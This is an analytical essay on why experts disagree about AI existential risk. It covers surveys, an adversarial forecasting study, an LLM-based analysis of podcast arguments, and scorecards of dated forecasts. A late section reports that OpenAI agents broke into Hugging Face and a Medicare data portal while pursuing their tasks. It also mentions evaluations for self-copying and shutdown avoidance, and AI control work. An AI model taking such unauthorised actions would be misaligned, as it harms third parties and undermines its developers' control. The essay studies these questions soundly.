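In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew some standard terms. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

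The table covers the four terms from AI safety. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
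| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The 63 per cent figure is a better measure of ignorance, though it is probably too high, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is roughly what Omohundro claimed. Specialists are also unfamiliar with many terms from their own subject. For example, 41 per cent of these experts knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a topic taught in university machine learning courses.

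People who knew the safety terms worried more, but not by much. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers, so it is odd that Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong. The gap was wider for the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

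A few safety researchers may account for much of that gap. Every average Field reports for this group is a whole number of sevenths, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Their average on the off switch was 1.29, on a scale where 1 means strong disagreement and 4 means agreement, so none of the seven can have agreed. The published percentages fit a total of 86 answers, with agreement from 3 of the 20 people who knew the term (15 per cent) and 27 of the other 66 (41 per cent). If all seven safety researchers were among the 20, removing them leaves 3 out of 13, or 23 per cent. Chance could easily produce the remaining difference in so small a group.

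Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning the argument makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about it, and people who take jobs in AI safety learn the vocabulary while working alongside worried colleagues. Experts who find the subject silly may also have ignored the survey invitation. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it, but the survey can't separate the two causes.

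The study also included a small experiment to test whether reading about the risks makes people more concerned. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four passages: Stuart Russell on alignment, the software engineer Bill Joy's old warning about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid picture of the near future, or a Wired article on the misuse of AI that never mentions extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance, and readers responded to the different passages in much the same way. Only 87 people took part in the experiment, about 22 for each passage, so it could have missed a modest effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes also doesn't give someone a thorough knowledge of the argument.

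The best-known figures on expert opinion come from a survey, led by Katja Grace, of thousands of AI researchers. According to the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and the average was between 15 and 20 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. Concern therefore extends beyond a clique in Berkeley, and critics who think otherwise are wrong. But if Field's sample is at all typical, most of the researchers behind those figures had never studied the argument, so their answers, whether worried or calm, are a poor guide to whether it survives scrutiny.

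### Two months with the other side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held a tournament on threats to human survival for experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For AI catastrophes more broadly, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, yet neither group persuaded the other much.

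In trying to explain the results, Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the argument before, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms. Peter McCluskey, one of the participants, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI was hype, and that he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed with them.

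In April and May 2023 the institute ran a second study to find out whether ignorance was the problem. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate their disagreement. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy paid for the study and suggested some of the concerned participants.

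The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky, by then an advocate, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent, and each had to summarise what the other believed. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was strictly defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

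| Group | Median before | Median after | Lowest and highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small drop among the concerned had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like a point from a debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

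At the end, the participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned participants attributed the same points to them. The sceptics could also explain instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to cut corners. When giving the concerned side's arguments, one sceptic included a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

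Nobody tested this understanding blind. A harder test would have mixed real statements with imitations and asked each side to spot the fakes. Three of the concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people still thought their opponents misunderstood them. But after 80 hours, it is hard to argue that these sceptics disagree only because they haven't heard the case.

The sceptics were an unusual group, though, because they had already gone through a tournament designed to persuade people and still gave estimates below 1 per cent. Anyone the argument easily converts had therefore been filtered out before the study began. The study shows that informed people can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, but not how many critics are as well informed as these. The journal Risk Analysis later published a peer-reviewed version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*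 (2025).

### Looking for a crux

The participants also searched for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers thought of about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising ones. No single event came close to explaining most of the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

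The next table covers five of the possible events and shows what each group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be if that event happened. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't have to be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.10% |
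| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| American economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The small effect of any one event is partly a matter of arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates he might hold after hearing the news, weighted by how likely each piece of news is:

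P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance to soon raising his estimate to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent risk already amounts to 0.1 per cent. The median sceptic thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that evaluators would find such an AI by 2030, a discovery that would multiply his estimate of the risk by ten. The median concerned participant put the chance of that discovery at 25 per cent. So the sceptics were willing to learn from events, but they and the concerned participants expected different events.

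Each group would also be strongly influenced if experts of its own kind changed their minds, but the median sceptic wouldn't shift at all if alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely treat such a change as a sign of new evidence than merely conform. Still, the finding gives some support to critics who say that people's beliefs about AI depend on who they associate with, and to the same suspicion about superforecasters.

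### Fast or slow

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outdo people at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and added other disasters, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the sceptics' median rose to 30 per cent and the concerned group's to 40. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made this its idea of the week.

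Much of the disagreement was therefore about time. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Changing the definition of catastrophe did less to narrow the gap. The median probability of an AI disaster that kills more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100 was 32 per cent among the concerned and 1 per cent among the sceptics, so the dispute wasn't just about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

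The two groups based their dates on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals on most continents died out after a more intelligent species arrived. A forecast can start from either, and the case for AI risk doesn't establish which one to use.

The two groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. The concerned group was readier to act on reasoning alone. The sceptics, like Pinker, distrusted long chains of assumptions and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, and they committed to changing their estimates if it appeared. Asking the same 22 people the same questions now, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, would show whether the sceptics have done so.

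### What podcast guests argue about

People who agree to spend weeks with their opponents are probably more reasonable than most. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) avoided that problem by studying people who had not volunteered to be studied. Koçak, Puranam and Truong, organisation researchers at business schools in Atlanta, Singapore and Bangkok, posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, which often run for two or three hours.

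Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, picked out the conclusions and listed the premises behind each. A third model compared the two versions and made the final choice. The models sorted premises into five types: facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, and values. They also filled in premises that a guest had left unsaid, which about three-quarters of the conclusions needed.

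This produced 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction and 106 pessimistic ones. The models then compared nearly all the possible pairs (9,182) and classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82 per cent of them. In these incompatible pairs, they searched for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, never debated each other on the programme. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but the models traced their disagreement to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could contain a rogue one, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second try.

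If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns of the next table would be the same.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 39% | 19% |
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Definitions | 5% | 4% |

So guests disagreed about what will happen, and what would cause it, far more than about facts or values. That fits the results of the adversarial collaboration and counts against the idea that one side cares less about humanity. However, the labels are open to interpretation. The models classified Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance as a factual claim, though a reader could as easily call it a forecast.

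Koçak and colleagues also had the models catalogue the causal stories on each side. Only two of about a hundred optimistic chains of reasoning explained away the fear of AI. One attributed it to status, on the grounds that clever men dread a machine that would take their place. The other compared it to a religion, on the grounds that believers invent mechanisms without evidence. Of about 115 pessimistic chains, six blamed complacency, denial or motivated reasoning for the lack of action. On this podcast, at least, worried guests explained away their opponents' views more often than calm guests did.

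These counts are probably too low. Guests in a three-hour interview with a courteous host have little reason to insult anyone, and the sample didn't include the people who call AI safety a doomsday cult on television. Comparisons with religion can also drop out of the count when objections are sorted. Andreessen told Fridman that claims nobody can test are religious speculation, and the models seem to have classified this, reasonably, as an objection about evidence.

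The catalogue also shows how often guests miss each other's arguments. Six optimistic chains, from five speakers, held that AI poses no threat because it lacks the drives that evolution gave to humans. Omohundro had already answered that argument with his chess robot, and Russell later did so with his coffee robot. LeCun also told Fridman that "doomers" expect one machine to take over suddenly, but Alexander doesn't expect that. Pessimists made mistakes too. Four of their chains described machines that turn hostile and rebel, as in the Terminator films, which isn't what the leading advocates predict.

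Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 chains against the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. They checked how the models had extracted the arguments, but not how the models had classified the disagreements. The study also can't show what a guest knew but didn't mention.

### What more reading would change

Some popular objections do seem to depend on not knowing the argument. The clearest examples are that people could switch an AI off and that AIs lack evolved drives, which critics often raise without mentioning the advocates' replies. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain all the disagreement, even on these points. If learning about scalable oversight caused the whole difference in Field's survey, and every respondent learned about it, agreement that people can always turn AIs off would still be 15 per cent, down from 35.

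Other disagreements remained after two months of study. Rosenberg and colleagues list four: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be hard for a very advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger. The sceptics could state the advocates' position on all of these and still gave a risk estimate around 200 times lower. Explaining the paperclip thought experiment again won't persuade such critics, so advocates have to argue about the speed of AI progress, training and politics.

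The gap between the two sides' estimates matters less for policy than its size suggests. Several of the sceptics said they were also worried about AI and that even a 1 per cent risk was high. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity just as they would to a 25 per cent chance, since both were "too damn high".

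## How the predictions of critics and advocates have turned out

Anyone can check a forecast that gives a date without knowing what its author earns, fears or hopes for. A good record doesn't guarantee that a forecaster's next prediction will be right, but it is a better guide to whom to trust than any theory about the forecaster's personality.

### A brain in a box in a basement

Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the parody about super-sized machines, has made the fullest case against Yudkowsky's record. He shares much of Yudkowsky's worry and thinks AI may deserve more attention than any other threat to human existence. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose and could only "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought many readers were adopting this estimate out of respect for Yudkowsky, so he collected some of Yudkowsky's older predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI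 Risk Estimates* (2022).

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology that could build things atom by atom to arrive "no later than 2010". He thought someone would almost certainly misuse it to destroy the world unless superintelligence came first. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI had arrived by the end of 2010.

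Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson bears more directly on the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team has a few deep insights and writes a program clever enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output might rise by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in little more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, and companies have since used enormous amounts of both to build today's AI systems, though neither man foresaw those systems.

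Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked his examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Some readers thought it unfair to hold an essay against Yudkowsky that he wrote when he was very young, since anybody might have written something silly at school. Garfinkel's answer seems good. He said that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it, and that the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one.

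Another critic made the better objection that working out new ideas is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". The critic argued that people with no embarrassing misses have mostly avoided making big claims. This critic also suspected Yudkowsky of overconfidence, but thought his record was a reason to take his ideas seriously, regardless of whether his percentages were right. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but replied that his own readers already took the danger seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

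He later admitted that he hadn't properly defended his claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, and that he might drop one of the examples. He still held that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and the evidence supports him. This bias weakens Yudkowsky's testimony about how likely and how sudden a catastrophe would be, but not the arguments readers can check for themselves.

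### Marking AI 2027

More recent advocates have made their forecasts easier to check. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of what AI would look like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got it all right, then lists exceptions. Two events came earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, when he had expected this in 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, when he had expected this in 2025. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. The assessment is a friendly one, since the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, had by then joined Kokotajlo in writing AI 2027.

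AI 2027, published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional company whose AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so it is fairer to judge its forecasts one at a time.

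In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the forecasts for 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though some did much better against the forecasts than others.

| Forecast for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
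| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | by June | by October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure is rough. The authors averaged the results by category, but averaging the separate predictions would have given 75 per cent, or 84 per cent if they had taken the median. Another problem is the measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person takes to do it. Progress on this measure was at 66 per cent of the pace on the graph originally published, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace on a trajectory from the authors' own model.

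*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is a self-assessment, and it admits that one of the predictions was already true when it was published. Most of the frightening events in *AI 2027* are set after 2025, so the grades don't cover them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the assessment wrote that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong".

At 65 per cent of the pace predicted in AI 2027, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Its authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It is therefore too early to say that AI 2027 has failed, though its dates have slipped.

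The scenario did badly on the prediction that matters most to its story, how much AI would speed up AI research. One author, replying to an outside check in the newsletter Second Thoughts, said the low score came mostly from a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, and less from slow progress since then. Evidence that appeared in November 2026 partly supports this explanation, which might otherwise sound like an excuse.

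### What AI was not supposed to do

Critics have mostly forecast what AI would fail to do, and the oldest of their examples have held up worst. GPT-4 solved Gary Marcus's puzzle about trophies. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

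LeCun has also given a general reason to expect failure. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong, an answer of n pieces is right with probability

(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

which shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Figures that OpenAI has published about its own research allow a rough check. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded at an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If tasks of four to eight hours are simply twice as long, LeCun's formula implies a success rate of 0.46 × 0.46, or about 21 per cent. OpenAI reports 35. Longer tasks do go wrong more often, as LeCun said, but less often than they would if the agents could never notice and repair a mistake.

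LeCun's boldest dated claim is still undecided. In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. Companies are still building their agents around such models, so a lot would have to change in the next three years for him to be right.

Marcus did better when he objected to other people's forecasts. In spring 2025 enthusiasts on social media claimed that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks that take a person more than an hour. Marcus rejected the claim as absurd in *The latest AI scaling graph*. In March 2026, near the end of those twelve months, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks. These are probably harder than average office work, so the comparison isn't exact, but Marcus seems to have been right. The success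 rate then doubled in seven months, so the enthusiasts may have been wrong only about the timing.

People who expected too much of AI have also made many failed predictions. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated claims, rates as "mostly false" Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also marks as false a forecast that gave a 60 per cent chance of one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced its result on a version of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026, so the forecaster was wrong about the year but perhaps not very wrong about the technology.

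The predictions of Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, are harder to assess because her best-known claims have no dates. In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she argued that researchers keep mistaking success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. If she is right, systems that excel on tests should keep disappointing people at work that nobody has turned into a test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, raises a related doubt about the most famous measure of AI progress, which tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can finish. A computer can score every task in it, none involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes have consequences in only a few, so he thinks the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. That conclusion goes too far, but nobody has yet shown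 that Mitchell's worry is out of date.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most disciplined record of any critic. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every New Year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has one section on what he nearly got wrong and another on what he missed in 2018. He predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. Large language models took off at the start of that period and build on a 2017 paper. He was right about the timing, but language models are a kind of deep learning rather than something beyond it.

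In mid-2026 Brooks retired his old prediction tables because, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, few dates were left and many things had gone in directions nobody expected. His new predictions run to 2036 and include the claim, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, that only Waymo and Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. He writes mostly about how slowly machines learn to handle the physical world. That supports Pinker's remark about messy nuisances, and it is a reason to doubt stories in which an AI covers the prairies with factories in a few months. It is little evidence about what goals an AI would have.

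Like the advocates, one sceptic has registered forecasts for about the same period as AI 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". "Particularly scary" is vague enough that the sceptic could deny having been wrong. The claim about self-improvement is more useful, because researchers have started to measure it.

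### Twice as fast

AI progress appeared to have sped up by spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This kind of acceleration can happen without AI improving AI.

METR then looked for the cause inside one company, Anthropic. METR's researchers had access to the company's internal data for about eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 staff. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

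The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports their tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *AI 2027* had forecast that AI would speed up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but the forecast, which had scored badly in February, looked much better by November.

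There are good reasons to treat the estimate with caution. It runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't answer Mitchell's question about messy ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that publishing the causes of the speed-up might help other companies go faster. That is a decent reason, but it means outsiders have to trust METR, which depends on AI companies for its access.

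Some advocates predicted too little acceleration this time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers hadn't expected much, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's researchers may therefore have been less inclined to find acceleration than a critic would suppose.

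The finding concerns the first premise, that AI systems which improve AI systems could produce rapid growth. It is the best evidence so far that the loop Good described has started, but it doesn't show that the loop will continue far past the human level. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of training on its own, so people still do the most important work. Its researchers saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, which counts against Chollet's argument in the short run. However, they changed their minds about bottlenecks several times. As Thorstad's argument implies, a loop that will later stall can look the same as this one at the beginning.

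There is much less support for Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a basement team that transforms the world economy in a week. A large company with huge data centres that doubles its pace over a year leaves people time to notice, which matters for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a warning does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

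Progress may also become harder to notice. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at publicly available models later in November, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Mowshowitz writes that an extrapolation he calls naive puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself. Anyone will be able to check this prediction by late 2027.

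### Bad locks or bad intentions

In 2016 Cegłowski complained that nobody could test the fear of AI by experiment. At the time, no AI was capable enough to misbehave in an interesting way. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Critics now have misbehaviour to observe, though they can still argue that the evidence is weak.

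These incidents bear mainly on the fourth premise, that developers can't reliably choose the goals a system ends up with. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company, but the agents seem to have been pursuing their task, which makes them more like Omohundro's chess robot than like Mink. The attack is good evidence that a trained system may ignore limits its developers take for granted, but weaker evidence that training gives systems hidden long-range goals. We also can't estimate how often agents do such things from two incidents without knowing how many times they didn't.

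Neither case shows that an AI could defeat humanity. The Australian government says it has no evidence that anyone's health records were accessed, and the portal is now offline.

In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) treats the Medicare breach as an ordinary security failure that has nothing to do with a coming superintelligence. Some of the details support him, because OpenAI's disclosure was poor by ordinary standards. The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox.

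Korman goes further and argues that the "doomers" are themselves the danger. He says they define superintelligence as an AI clever enough to get past any security control, so that controls become pointless by definition and only alignment is worth working on. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that "in the long run" the only recourse is to make AIs not want to do bad things.

This is partly fair to Yudkowsky and Soares, who do expect every attempt at containment to fail in the end. But they argue for that conclusion by comparing armies and species, rather than defining it to be true. The quotation also concerns the long run. Alexander expects many generations of weaker systems first, and good security could contain those. Some AI-safety researchers work on this problem, known as AI control, by designing safeguards that would hold even if a model were hostile.

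The two readings of the breach are compatible, because it is both a reason to improve security and evidence about the agent. Korman explains why the agent could get in, but an advocate would also want to know why it tried. Better security would do a lot to limit the damage, but it wouldn't answer that question.

### Marking a warning that has not come true

People sometimes treat humanity's survival so far as a point against the advocates. How much it counts depends on how likely the advocates thought a catastrophe was by now.

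Suppose that three people make forecasts for the twenty years from 2026 to 2045. A sceptic gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in the whole period, a moderate advocate gives 20 per cent, and a pessimist gives 95. Each spreads the risk evenly, so the moderate puts 1 percentage point on each year. A listener begins by thinking that the sceptic and the moderate are equally likely to have the right model of the world. After two quiet years, the moderate's model has made the quiet 98 per cent likely and the sceptic's 99.9 per cent. The listener's trust in the moderate should therefore fall from 50 per cent to

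0.98 / (0.98 + 0.999) ≈ 0.495

which is hardly a change at all. The table gives the result of the same calculation for both advocates, each compared with the sceptic alone.

| Forecast of catastrophe by the end of 2045 | Trust after 2 quiet years | Trust after 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49.5% | 45% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 5% |

Twenty years without a catastrophe would discredit the pessimist's forecast but barely affect the moderate's, which gave a catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. This makes a moderate warning hard for critics to refute, but it isn't a flaw in the warning. A doctor who gives a patient a 20 per cent chance of a heart attack isn't wrong if the patient stays well. People can check the doctor's estimate by seeing whether about twenty in a hundred such patients had heart attacks, but they can't check the moderate's forecast this way because there is only one Earth to observe.

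An advocate can also avoid being tested by moving the date. If someone announces every year that the next twenty years carry a 95 per cent risk, the latest forecast always has twenty years left to run. The remedy is to keep the old forecasts and grade those, as Brooks does and AI 2027 has begun to do.

The table omits Yudkowsky's central claim because it applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence, so the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't count for or against him. Until somebody builds one, he can be judged only on his claims about what happens in the meantime.

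The next best thing is to compare people's forecasts on questions that will soon have answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so the scores should help to show who is right. But Epoch says an important difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, who have longer timelines, is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Both could correctly predict the same score and still disagree about timelines. To test that disagreement, somebody would have to give an AI a job that nobody has turned into a test, such as running a small business for a year, and have each of them predict the result beforehand.
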